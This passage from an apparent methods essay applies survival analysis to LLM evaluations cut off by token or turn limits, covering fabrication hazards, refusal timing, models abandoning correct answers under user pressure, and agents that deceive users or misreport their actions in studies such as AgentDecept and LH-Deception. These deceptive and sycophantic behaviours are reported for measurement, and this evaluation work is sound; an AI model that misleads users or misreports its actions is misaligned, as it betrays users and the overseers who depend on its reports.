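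Higher reasoning effort also means more cut-offs unless the token limit rises too. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests whether models invent information about things that do not exist, found a lower hallucination rate for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort than at low effort. But at medium and high effort, the model also tended to reason past the token limit. If unfinished responses were counted as free of hallucination, the cut-offs could account for some or all of the improvement. Continuing a random sample of those responses would show how much.

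## Rare behaviours and lengths beyond the limit

An evaluator can't always continue the saved responses. The provider may have withdrawn the model, or the product may write texts that are too long to check in practice. If the test stopped at 4,000 tokens and the product writes reports of 40,000, the evaluator has to extrapolate.

Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen curves end at the longest observed length, where the risk set becomes empty. Beyond that point, an estimate depends entirely on an assumed hazard. If outputs are cut off at 4,000 tokens, a hazard that drops to zero at token 4,001 and one that doubles there fit the data equally well. Evidence for choosing between them has to come from outside the test, mainly from studies of where errors occur in long responses.

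### How accuracy changes along a response

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarize Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries could be up to 30% of the article's length. Software split each summary into single facts and scored how well the article supported each one, from 0 to 1. The table shows two small open-weight models' average scores in each fifth of their long summaries of 8,000-token articles.

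| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Llama's score falls through most of the summary, then drops sharply, by 0.08, in the last fifth. Mistral's is roughly flat until the last fifth, where it drops by the same amount. But at six of the eight article lengths, Mistral's last fifth scored no worse than the average of the first four fifths. Part of the drop could come from the scoring, which compares each fact with one piece of the article at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several pieces may get a low score.

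These results are hard to convert into a per-token hazard. Three of the four models also became less faithful towards the end of summaries of only 100 to 200 words, a length at which a long summary has barely started. The decline therefore seems to depend at least partly on how close the text is to its end. An evaluator doesn't know where the last fifth of a cut-off response would have been, so cannot place the response on this scale. A length limit would also remove the least faithful part of Llama's long summaries and make the model look more faithful than it is.

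A hazard measured with one way of generating text may not apply to another, even with the same model. When Llama summarized a 7,000-token article in chunks and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

### Why longer biographies contain more errors

Zhao and colleagues generated biographies with GPT-4o and found that external sources supported 94.5% of the claims when the prompt asked for 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. If each longer biography extended the shorter one, with claims spread evenly, the error rate would rise from 5.5% in the first 100 words to 10.1% in the next 100, then level off at 10.6% in the remaining 300.

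But a biography requested at a short length differs from the opening of a long one, as the two biographies of Nisar Ahmad Kakru showed. To choose a length limit, an evaluator needs to know how accuracy varies by position within long responses. Zhao and colleagues give a rough measure of this, with 97.1% of claims correct in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. These figures also suggest that the error rate rises early and then changes little.

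They tested three explanations for the decline. The first was that early errors lead to later ones, so they put a false statement in the first sentence and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only half a point, and accuracy across all the text after the first sentence was slightly higher than without the false statement. The second was that errors are more likely after a long text. They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on another topic, and its accuracy stayed close to 92.5% whether the earlier section was short or more than 400 words long.

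The explanation the evidence supported was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Responses with 400 words on one part of a person's life were less accurate than responses with 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when each response covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found something similar in older models that describe images. The models tended to mention nonexistent objects late in a description, but did so earlier when the researchers cropped the image or supplied two opening sentences of description, both of which left less to describe.

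If this explanation is right, token position is only a stand-in for how much the model has used up of its knowledge. The hazard might rise at token 200 for an obscure scientist and at token 5,000 for a famous one. Evaluators should therefore extrapolate separately for subjects the model knows well and subjects it does not.

### Evidence from newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o also tend to become less accurate as they write. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks with long answers that have only one correct form, such as the product of two matrices or the complement of a DNA sequence. Models were more accurate early in an answer than late.

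Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they found that earlier errors strongly affected later accuracy. When 15% of the preceding items were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Part of this effect comes from matching items by position, since one skipped letter in a DNA sequence misaligns every letter after it. So they edited the model's partial DNA answers and had it write the next letter again. Adding errors reduced accuracy, and correcting errors raised it less. Length separately reduced accuracy, with 95% of that drop occurring by about the 67th letter.

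The two studies may disagree because the tasks differ. In the DNA task, the accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. In a biography, a wrong birth date has little bearing on which awards someone won. Invented references may fall between these two cases. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test with several turns of conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated in later turns 3.9% of the incorrect references from its first turn, and GPT-5.2 repeated 20.5%.

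The best evidence on much longer texts comes from stories that contradict themselves. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find the contradictions. The number of contradictions grew roughly linearly with length, as it would if the rate per word were constant. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, about one contradiction for every nine stories of 10,000 words. But the linear growth comes from comparing stories of different lengths, and within a story the contradictions tended to appear around the middle. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable but unproven first guess for long texts.

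### Error rates and the hazard of a first error

Most of these studies measure the share of claims at each position that are false. The hazard of a *first* fabrication can follow quite a different pattern, because it is calculated only over responses that contain no fabrication up to that point.

Suppose again that half of the biographies are about famous people and have a 1% chance of error in each claim, while the other half are about obscure people and have a 17% chance. These chances stay the same throughout each response.

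| Claim | Share of claims that are false | Hazard of a first false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 3.3% |
| 31 | 9% | 1.1% |

The hazard falls because most biographies of obscure people soon contain an error and leave the risk set. By claim 31, almost all the remaining biographies are about famous people. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, but someone who saw only the pooled hazard might conclude that the model becomes more accurate as it writes.

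For the same reason, errors that cause further errors cannot raise the hazard of a first one, but they matter when an evaluator counts every fabrication. A shortage of reliable facts can raise the hazard of a first error even in a response with no errors so far.

### Where refusals begin

Refusals usually come at the very start of a response. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,512 refusals from seven open-weight models that always chose the most probable next token. Only 31 opened as if the model were going to comply and then explicitly declined. In those 31, the model began to decline after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens in all but one. A simple classifier could predict a refusal almost perfectly from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt.

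However, the study capped responses at 128 tokens, so a model that complied for 200 tokens and then declined would count as not refusing. For Llama 3.1 8B, responses that were not refusals averaged 124 tokens, so the cap must have cut off most of them. The results show that the hazard of refusal is high at the start and very low between tokens 64 and 128, but they don't cover later refusals.

Whether a reasoning model refuses can be settled before its answer begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish ten times from that point. If all ten endings agree, the text so far has probably settled the decision. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the endings usually agreed after the first few sentences, while in GPT-OSS-20B agreement developed more gradually. They chose prompts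 whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, so the results do not show how often refusals form late.

Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded the few responses whose reasoning did not finish within the token limit. This probably made little difference to their results, but the same exclusion could bias a refusal rate if a model reasons longest about borderline requests. When the limit cuts off the reasoning, the refusal is missing from the output even if it would have been the first sentence of the answer.

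### When no response shows the behaviour

Suppose an evaluator follows 300 independent responses to token 4,000 and finds no fabrications. The true rate could easily be above zero, but the estimated rate and its standard error from Greenwood's formula are both zero. The bootstrap also gives a standard error of zero, because every resample contains no fabrications.

If the true rate by token 4,000 is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in 300 responses is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

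*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

When no fabrications are found, a common shortcut for the 95% upper bound on their rate is to divide 3 by the number of responses, which gives 1% for 300 responses. This assumes that the checker catches every fabrication. If it catches 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.25%. The bound also rises if the responses are not independent. Ten identical responses to each of 30 prompts count as 30 observations, for which the exact bound is 9.5%.

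Extending the bound to 40,000 tokens requires an assumption about the hazard. Let *H*(*t*) be the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards up to position *t*. When the hazard at each token is small,

Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) ≈ 1 − exp(−*H*(*t*)).

The test shows that *H*(4,000) is at most about 0.01. If the hazard is constant, *H*(40,000) is ten times as large, so the upper bound on the rate is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. The table gives the bound for other hazard shapes, assuming that all 300 responses were still being written at token 4,000 and that we want the rate for responses that continue to token 40,000.

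| Hazard | Upper bound by token 40,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Zero after token 4,000 | 1% |
| Falls in proportion to 1/√*t* | 3.1% |
| Constant | 9.5% |
| 1.6 times as high after token 4,000 | 14% |
| Rises in proportion to *t* | 63% |
| No assumption | 100% |

All of these hazards are consistent with 300 clean responses. The factor of 1.6 is roughly the ratio between how far Llama's score falls short of 1 in the last fifth of its summaries and how far it falls short in the first fifth. That score is not a hazard, but the example shows that even a moderate rise in the hazard makes the 9.5% too low. For refusals, a falling hazard is more plausible. I would not use 9.5% as a safety guarantee for fabrication without evidence that the hazard stays flat.

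Responses that end early provide less information about the hazard. If the 300 responses averaged only 1,000 tokens, the evaluator checked 300,000 tokens instead of 1.2 million. The bound on a constant hazard is then about 1 in 100,000 per token, which puts the bound on the probability of the behaviour at 33% for a response that runs to 40,000 tokens.

The choice between many short responses and fewer long ones also depends on whether the hazard is constant. Running 300 responses to token 40,000 takes 12 million tokens, and if none contains a fabrication, the upper bound at that length is 1%. Running 3,000 responses to token 4,000 takes the same number of tokens, but finding no fabrications in them gives a 1% bound at token 40,000 only if the hazard is constant.

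### Responses that would never show the behaviour

The extrapolations with a constant or rising hazard imply that every response would eventually contain a fabrication if it went on long enough. That may be wrong. Cure models, which come mainly from cancer research, allow for a share of cases that will never have the event. The survival function becomes

*S*(*t*) = π + (1 − π) × *S*₁(*t*),

where π is the share that would never show the behaviour and *S*₁(*t*) is the survival function for the rest, which we can call the susceptible responses. As *t* grows, *S*₁(*t*) approaches zero and the curve flattens out at π.

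If a truncated response contains no fabrication, it is hard to tell whether one would have appeared later. Suppose 10% of responses contain a fabrication by token 4,000. Perhaps 20% of responses are susceptible and half of those already contain one, or perhaps all are susceptible but the hazard is much lower. The table shows both possibilities, assuming that the hazard is constant among susceptible responses and that no response ends naturally.

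| By token | 20% susceptible | All susceptible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 16,000 | 18.8% | 34.4% |
| 40,000 | 20% | 65% |

Up to token 4,000, the two curves differ by at most about 0.7 percentage points. With 300 responses, the standard error at token 2,000 is about 1.3 points, so the data cannot distinguish them. Software will still produce an estimate of π, but the estimate will depend mostly on the curve assumed for the susceptible responses.

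A long flat stretch in the curve would show that only some responses are susceptible to fabrication. Suppose 100 responses are still free of fabrication at token 16,000 and the evaluator follows them to token 40,000. We would expect one or two new fabrications if only 20% of the original responses were susceptible, but 47 if all were. The flat stretch must include many responses, because a curve that stays level with only three responses left in the risk set shows very little.

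The problem is easier for language models than for medicine because a response that ends without the behaviour can never show it later, whereas a doctor can rarely be sure that a patient is cured. The Aalen–Johansen estimator already uses this information, so a cure model is needed only for responses still unfinished at the limit. A cure model cannot help when a test records no events, because 300 responses without the behaviour are equally consistent with no response being susceptible and with every response having a tiny hazard.

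### Counting samples instead of tokens

An evaluator can also miss rare behaviour by sampling each prompt too few times. Davidov and colleagues, whose *T* is a number of samples, calculate a lower bound *L* for each prompt instead of estimating the rate. For 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes at sample *L* or later.

If we knew a prompt's chance of an unsafe response, and the samples were independent, we could calculate the bound *L* directly. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the probability that the first 105 samples are all safe is 90%, so *L* is 106. In practice the chance is unknown, so the method trains a model to predict *L* from the prompt, then corrects its predictions using a separate set of calibration prompts.

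Suppose the model proposes a bound of 100 for each of 1,000 calibration prompts, and the budget allows an average of 25 samples per prompt. The evaluator randomly gives each prompt either 100 samples, with a probability of one in four, or none. About 250 prompts get samples. If 20 of them produce an unsafe response before sample 100, each counts four times, to stand for the prompts that got no samples. The estimated failure rate is

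20 × 4 / 1,000 = 8%.

This is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. The evaluator set the probabilities and so knows the weights exactly. The estimated failure rate of 8% is below the 10% allowed, so the bound can be raised. The method tries bounds in order from cautious to ambitious and keeps the last one before the estimated failure rate exceeds 10%.

It also caps the bounds at a number of samples, *L*, that the evaluator chooses in advance. This avoids the extrapolation problem because the evaluator only needs to know whether *T* is at least *L*. Observing *L* safe samples for a prompt is enough to establish that, even if the first unsafe response would have come much later.

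The guarantee holds for any language model, however poor the predictions, and even when successive samples from the same prompt depend on each other. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

90% − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With weights of up to 4, a δ of 5% and 20,000 calibration prompts, the subtracted term is 7.4 percentage points, so the guaranteed share is 82.6%. With 1,000 prompts it is only 57%. The guarantee is therefore weak for small studies, although the bounds may perform much better than it requires.

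In the toxicity test mentioned earlier, the calibrated bounds held at close to the 90% target rate at every budget, and they rose as the budget grew. Davidov and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B the first half of each of 99,442 sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset to complete, and labelled the completions with an automatic toxicity classifier. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, so their bounds were lower than necessary. But in an experiment with artificial data, where the true probabilities were known, the uncalibrated bounds failed too often.

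The 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts. An evaluator who picks the prompts with the highest bounds cannot assume that 90% of those bounds hold. The guarantee may also fail if users send different kinds of prompts from those in the calibration set. The classifier's mistakes also count as real events or real safe responses.

The method also requires the sampling limit for every calibration prompt, including those where an unsafe response came before the limit was reached. An evaluator who sets the limits knows them, but someone working from old logs may not. For such data, *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that instead estimates the chance of seeing the event before the cut-off.

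Applying this to fabrication would be expensive. The toxicity experiment needed about 30 million responses, which is feasible with an automatic classifier. Zhao and colleagues' fact-checking method costs about 6.7 cents per biography, so checking 30 million biographies would cost about $2 million.

Length limits also affect this sample count, since each sample is a response that may be cut off. Suppose 1 in 100 complete biographies contains a fabrication, but the limit cuts off half of those biographies before the fabrication appears. If the evaluator counts the cut-off ones as safe, the chance seems to be 1 in 200, and the bound is 22 samples when it should be 11. Calibration would not reveal the error, because the same limit also cuts off fabrications in the calibration data.

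## Conversations and agent runs cut off at a turn limit

Tests of chatbots and agents often stop after a fixed number of turns. Suppose a user keeps asking a model about one little-known scientist, and the test ends after four turns. If the model has invented nothing by then, the conversation is right-censored at turn 4, just as the biography was at token 1,000. Because a test may have only 8 or 20 turns, many conversations have the event at the same turn. The usual method for such data is discrete-time hazard regression, which also estimates how the risk depends on what has happened in the conversation so far.

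### One row for each turn at risk

The evaluator makes a table with one row for every turn each conversation spends in the risk set. The outcome is 1 if the behaviour first appears in that turn and 0 otherwise. Here are the outcomes for three conversations, which produce nine rows.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model invents an award in turn 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No row |
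| The user gets what they need and leaves after turn 2 | 0 | 0 | No row | No row |
| Nothing invented by the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary logistic regression on these rows estimates the hazard:

log(*h*ᵢ(*t*) / (1 − *h*ᵢ(*t*))) = αₜ + β*x*ᵢ(*t*).

Here *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the hazard for conversation *i* at turn *t*, and *x*ᵢ(*t*) is a feature of the conversation, such as whether the user has just challenged a claim. The turn indicators αₜ are constants, one for each turn, that let the hazard follow any pattern over turns. Without features, the fitted hazard at each turn is the number of events divided by the size of the risk set (1/2 at turn 3), so the model reproduces the Kaplan–Meier curve.

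Nine rows from three conversations can be treated as nine observations in logistic regression. The probability of the first conversation is (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × *h*(3), which is the same product that logistic regression computes for three separate rows. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) traces this use of logistic regression to a 1988 paper by Efron. Confidence intervals should still come from resampling prompts.

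The coefficient β is the logarithm of an odds ratio. If the hazard is 2% per turn and a challenge triples the odds, the hazard after a challenge is 5.8%. Over ten turns, the event would occur in 18% of conversations without a challenge and 45% of those with a challenge at every turn.

A token limit can also stop a reply partway through a turn. *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026), which deals with health records, enters a 0 for the interval in which a patient drops out. Doing the same for an unfinished reply would count the missing text as free of the behaviour being measured. Leaving the row out is safer, unless the behaviour has already appeared in it.

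### Giving up a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long nine models stick to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. They used a 700-question benchmark and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. Up to eight scripted follow-ups then challenged that answer by asking "Are you sure?", claiming expertise or agreeing with a wrong answer the model had never given. The study counts the first incorrect answer as the event and treats a conversation with no incorrect answer after eight follow-ups as censored. The data contain 36,951 turns.

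Their main predictor was semantic drift, which measures how much the user's messages change in meaning. They converted each message to a vector and calculated the drift between consecutive messages as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Cumulative drift is the sum of these values up to a given turn.

They compared three kinds of survival model. A Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by a constant factor, but it doesn't assume how the baseline hazard changes over time. An accelerated-failure-time model assumes that features stretch or compress the time to the event, *T*, so that log *T* = μ + σε, where μ depends on the features and ε is random. A random survival forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the conversations into groups with different survival.

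| Model | Ranking accuracy | Average prediction error | Error at turn 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.446 |
| Accelerated failure time, Weibull | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.027 |
| Accelerated failure time, log-normal | 0.872 | 0.180 | 0.000 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 | 0.084 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the model correctly predicts which one fails first, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Prediction error is an average squared difference, as are the CRATER scores.

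Li and colleagues conclude that accelerated-failure-time models suit this problem best, but the ranking scores differ little and I do not trust the error scores. Predicting 50% for every conversation would give an error of 0.25, and the Cox model does worse than that from turn 3 onwards. The error of zero at turn 8 means perfect prediction, which is hard to believe given that only 88 of the 140 test conversations in a later experiment had failed by the end. The scoring may have mishandled censored conversations. If it counted every conversation as over by turn 8, a model that predicted failure for all of them would get a perfect score. Alternatively, the features may have contained information about the outcome.

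### Grouping conversations by their own future

The study mainly compares high-risk conversations, which it describes as the quarter with the most cumulative drift, with low-risk ones. Median survival was 4.2 turns in the high-risk group and 7.8 or more in the low-risk group. Yet the regressions found that cumulative drift was protective. These results could both be true, because the regressions adjust for other features and the grouping does not, but the groups may not match their description.

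The high-risk median also changes with the survival model, from 4.1 turns for one Cox model to 4.6 for the forest. If drift alone had defined the groups, the top quarter would have contained the same conversations for every model, and the observed median would not have changed. Either each model's predicted risk defined the groups, or the medians are predictions. An observed median also could not be 4.2, because the median of whole turns is either a whole number or halfway between two.

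The timing of the drift measurement also matters. The Cox models use cumulative drift up to the current turn, which is sound. But quartiles and accelerated-failure-time models of this kind require one number per conversation. The paper calls these numbers conversation-level summaries and does not give the turn at which they stop. If they cover every turn up to the failure or the limit, they depend on how long the conversation lasted.

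Suppose drift has no effect on failure, every conversation has a 20% hazard of failing at each turn, and each message adds 0.25 to cumulative drift. About a quarter of conversations (0.8^6, or 26%) reach turn 7, and these have the most drift because they had the most messages. Grouping conversations by total drift would make drift look protective, but only because conversations that survive longer accumulate more of it.

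This bias cannot explain why the high-drift group failed sooner, because it works in the other direction. But it could explain some or all of the finding that cumulative drift lengthens survival by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 in the accelerated-failure-time models. The bias would disappear if the summaries covered all eight scripted messages whether or not the model had failed, provided that nothing the model wrote affected the script. The protective effect in the Cox models is more credible because they compare conversations at the same turn. But even in the Cox models, the cumulative sum includes the latest jump, so the two effects are hard to interpret separately.

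The one-row-per-turn table avoids the problem if each row contains only what was known before the model replied. A simpler solution is to choose a turn, say turn 3, and keep only the conversations that are still consistent at the end of that turn. The evaluator groups these by their drift up to that point and compares what happens from turn 4 onwards.

The timing of information also affects the study's warning system, which raises an alert when the predicted chance of failure within two turns is high. It warned of 76% of failures in advance, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that stayed consistent. A live system could not know the drift in later turns, so these results would carry over to live use only if the predictions used no later information. *DialFork* (2026) tests methods for finding the turn where a dialogue leaves its intended workflow,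 and it separately tests methods that must decide after each turn and methods that read the complete dialogue first.

### Agents that wait for a larger reward

The waiting experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues is much larger, with 84,540 runs from eight model families. It imitates the Stanford marshmallow test. An agent can end the run at any of the 20 steps by eating one marshmallow, or wait until the end and get two. The experiment varied the agent's persona, its stated craving for marshmallows, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

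They fitted the logistic model described above, with an indicator for each step. The odds of claiming the reward at a given step were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. The odds for agents with no stated feeling about marshmallows were about a quarter of those for agents told they craved them. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 10%, and showing them other agents' choices made no clear difference.

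About 6% of runs ended at the first step, and the hazard was low after that. The pattern varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's claims came mostly in the first few steps, while Llama 3.1 8B had a second rise near the end. A single odds ratio for a persona averages over these patterns. Testing whether a child persona matters more at the start would require a regression with separate persona effects for early and late steps.

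The late rise might also not occur at the same steps in a longer test. The prompts told agents how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so a model could respond to how close the end was.

Bogdanov and colleagues treat the runs that waited throughout as censored at step 20, but these runs are complete, because an agent that has received two marshmallows can no longer settle for one. The distinction does not change the curve, since every run had the same limit, but it means the share of agents that never claimed is final.

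That share was about 82%, yet the paper reports a median time to claim of 17 steps. A survival curve that never falls below 82% has no median. The paper describes 17 as the median among the runs that claimed, but this does not fit its restricted mean of 16.47 steps. Steps are numbered from 0 to 19. If the runs that waited, 82.45% of the total, count as 19 steps each, they contribute 15.67 steps to that mean. The other 17.55% contribute the remaining 0.8 or so, which is an average of about 4.6 steps per run. If their median were 17, at least half of them would have lasted to step 17 or later, and their average would be at least 8.5.

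The reported median of 17 is almost certainly the average of 512 separate medians, one for each cell, where a cell is one model under one combination of conditions. The appendix gives the figure as 16.9785, which cannot be the median of whole-numbered steps but does equal 8,693 divided by 512. It also labels the matching figures for the two social conditions as means across cells. If runs that waited were entered as step 19, most cells would have a median of 19, and the few where most agents claimed early would pull the average down to 17.

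Averaging across cells also explains a discrepancy in the claim rate. The paper reports that 14,025 agents, or 17.6%, claimed the reward, but 14,025 out of 84,540 is 16.6%. The higher figure is the average of the cells' claim rates, which weights every cell equally regardless of how many runs it has. Either figure can be useful, but only 16.6% matches the reported count.

### How close these outcomes are to dishonesty

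A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure may be telling the user what they want to hear, which is close to deception, or it may have become unsure. Li and colleagues count both as the same event. An evaluator could separate them by asking the question again in a new conversation, without the pressure, and checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a check of this kind. Before a customer-service conversation begins, the model has to say whether the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. A later denial counts as a lie only if the model answered correctly. The conversations have at most ten agent turns, and the study reports the share that contain a lie.

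Claiming the marshmallow early is further from dishonesty, because the rules allowed it at any time. The closest that experiment comes to measuring honesty is the share of agents that gave reasons both for waiting and for eating, which rose from 0.8% among early claims to 2.8% among late ones. But different models tended to claim at different times, so the rise does not show that any one model became less consistent.

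### Whether anyone has timed deception

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published survival or hazard analysis of the turn at which a model first deceives or fabricates. The closest studies report rates, such as the per-turn hallucination rates in *HalluHard*, which rise over the conversation for research questions and medical guidelines but fall for coding. These rates cover all conversations, including those that already contained a hallucination. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) locates the first unsupported fact, but only within a single response.

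*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) may have the best data for such an analysis. The study gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and added pressure such as a conflicting order from an authority. A model-based judge compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions. For each misleading report, the judge recorded the turn in which it appeared, when the agent had learned the relevant fact, and whether the agent later corrected itself.

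These records would be enough to build the one-row-per-turn table. The event would be the first misleading report, and finishing the task without one would be a competing event. Runs averaged 16 turns out of a possible 60, so the agent probably finished the task in most of them. The resulting rate could be higher than the published one, which excludes reports that the agent later corrected.

Under the judge's timing rule, a failure at turn 7 can count as known to the agent only from turn 8, because the agent writes each message before it sees the results of any actions in that message. Later evidence may show that a claim was false, but not that the agent knew it was false when it made the claim.

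Zhang and colleagues also count undecided runs separately from honest ones, which affects how the models compare. Among runs with a clear verdict, GPT-6 Astra misled the user in 7 of 405 (1.7%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 10 of 466 (2.1%). But 72 of Astra's 477 runs had no clear verdict, compared with 11 of DeepSeek's. Astra's rate over all runs could therefore be anywhere from 1.5% to 16.6%, while DeepSeek's could be no higher than 4.4%.

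### Several limits at once

Agent runs usually have more than one limit. *Forage V2* (2026), a system in which agents collect data or work on mathematics, limits the turns per round, the time per call and the number of rounds. The censoring turn is the turn at which any limit first stops the run.

Suppose each run stops after 40 turns or 60,000 output tokens, whichever comes first. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens per turn reaches the turn limit, while one that writes 3,000 reaches the token limit at turn 20. If agents write more when their tools keep failing, and are also more likely then to report a false success, the token limit cuts short the runs most likely to include a false report.

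The evaluator can correct for this with inverse-probability weights by running the logistic regression on the same table, with being cut off as the outcome. *Considerations for Estimating Causal Effects of Informatively Timed Treatments* (2025) estimates the hazard of censoring this way, with months in place of turns. The number of failed tool calls would be a good feature. The number of tokens used so far would not work near the token limit, because no run continues past that limit. The evaluator would do better to set the token and time limits so high that the turn limit nearly always comes first.

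Some limits interrupt a run without ending it. In *Forage V2*, an agent that uses up its turns for one round hands over to an evaluator and can continue in the next, so the turn count has to continue across rounds. Zhang and colleagues limited each reply to 8,092 tokens. An agent whose reply hits such a limit may continue from its own unfinished message. The cut-off may change what the agent does next, so the row needs a flag even though the run is not censored at that point.

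*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) set a limit of 40 turns, and the longest run by either of the two models it reports took 28, so no runs were cut off. Publishing the longest run next to the limit is an easy way to show this.

### Runs that finish early and users who leave

A completed task can end a run before the agent faces the pressure under study. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority's notice at the start, and reran them with the notice delayed. Deception fell from all 24 runs to 12 of 23 when the notice came at turn 2. Some of that fall is expected, because they chose tasks that had already produced deception. When they scheduled the notice for turn 15, only 9 of 24 runs lasted that long.

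Comparing those 9 runs with the other 15 would again group runs by something that happens later in the run, because a run has to last 15 turns to receive the notice. The one-row-per-turn table avoids this by marking the notice as present only from the turn when it arrives. A run that ends earlier contributes only rows without the notice.

Simulated users can also end a conversation. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions over as many as 50 turns, and a session ends when the simulated user runs out of patience. Half the sessions had ended by about turn 15 for the best models and by about turn 10 for the others. If a study of fabrication used the same design, the later turns would come mostly from conversations that had gone well. The user's departure is a competing event if real users would leave too, but it is censoring, and probably informative, if the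 question is what the model would have said to a more patient user.

A conversation can also end because the user is satisfied, which can distort the measured rate of deception. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models 14 linked business tasks under a simulated supervisor, who could ask for up to three attempts at each. The share of attempts that were deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for one version of DeepSeek V3. This share depends partly on the supervisor. Suppose a model lies in its first attempt at every task but is honest if asked to try again. If the supervisor believes every lie, there are 14 attempts and all are deceptive. If the supervisor rejects every lie and accepts the honest second attempt, half of the 28 attempts are deceptive, even though the model's tendency to lie is the same. Recording the attempt at which the model first lies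 on each task would give the same result in both cases.

A lie about a future action can't be detected if the run ends before the agent acts. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents in a game announce their next move, then compared each announcement with the move that followed. Even without permission to lie, agents broke 44% of their announcements, though some of these may have been changes of plan rather than lies. In a ten-turn game, broken announcements can be observed for at most nine turns, so the table should have no row for the tenth.
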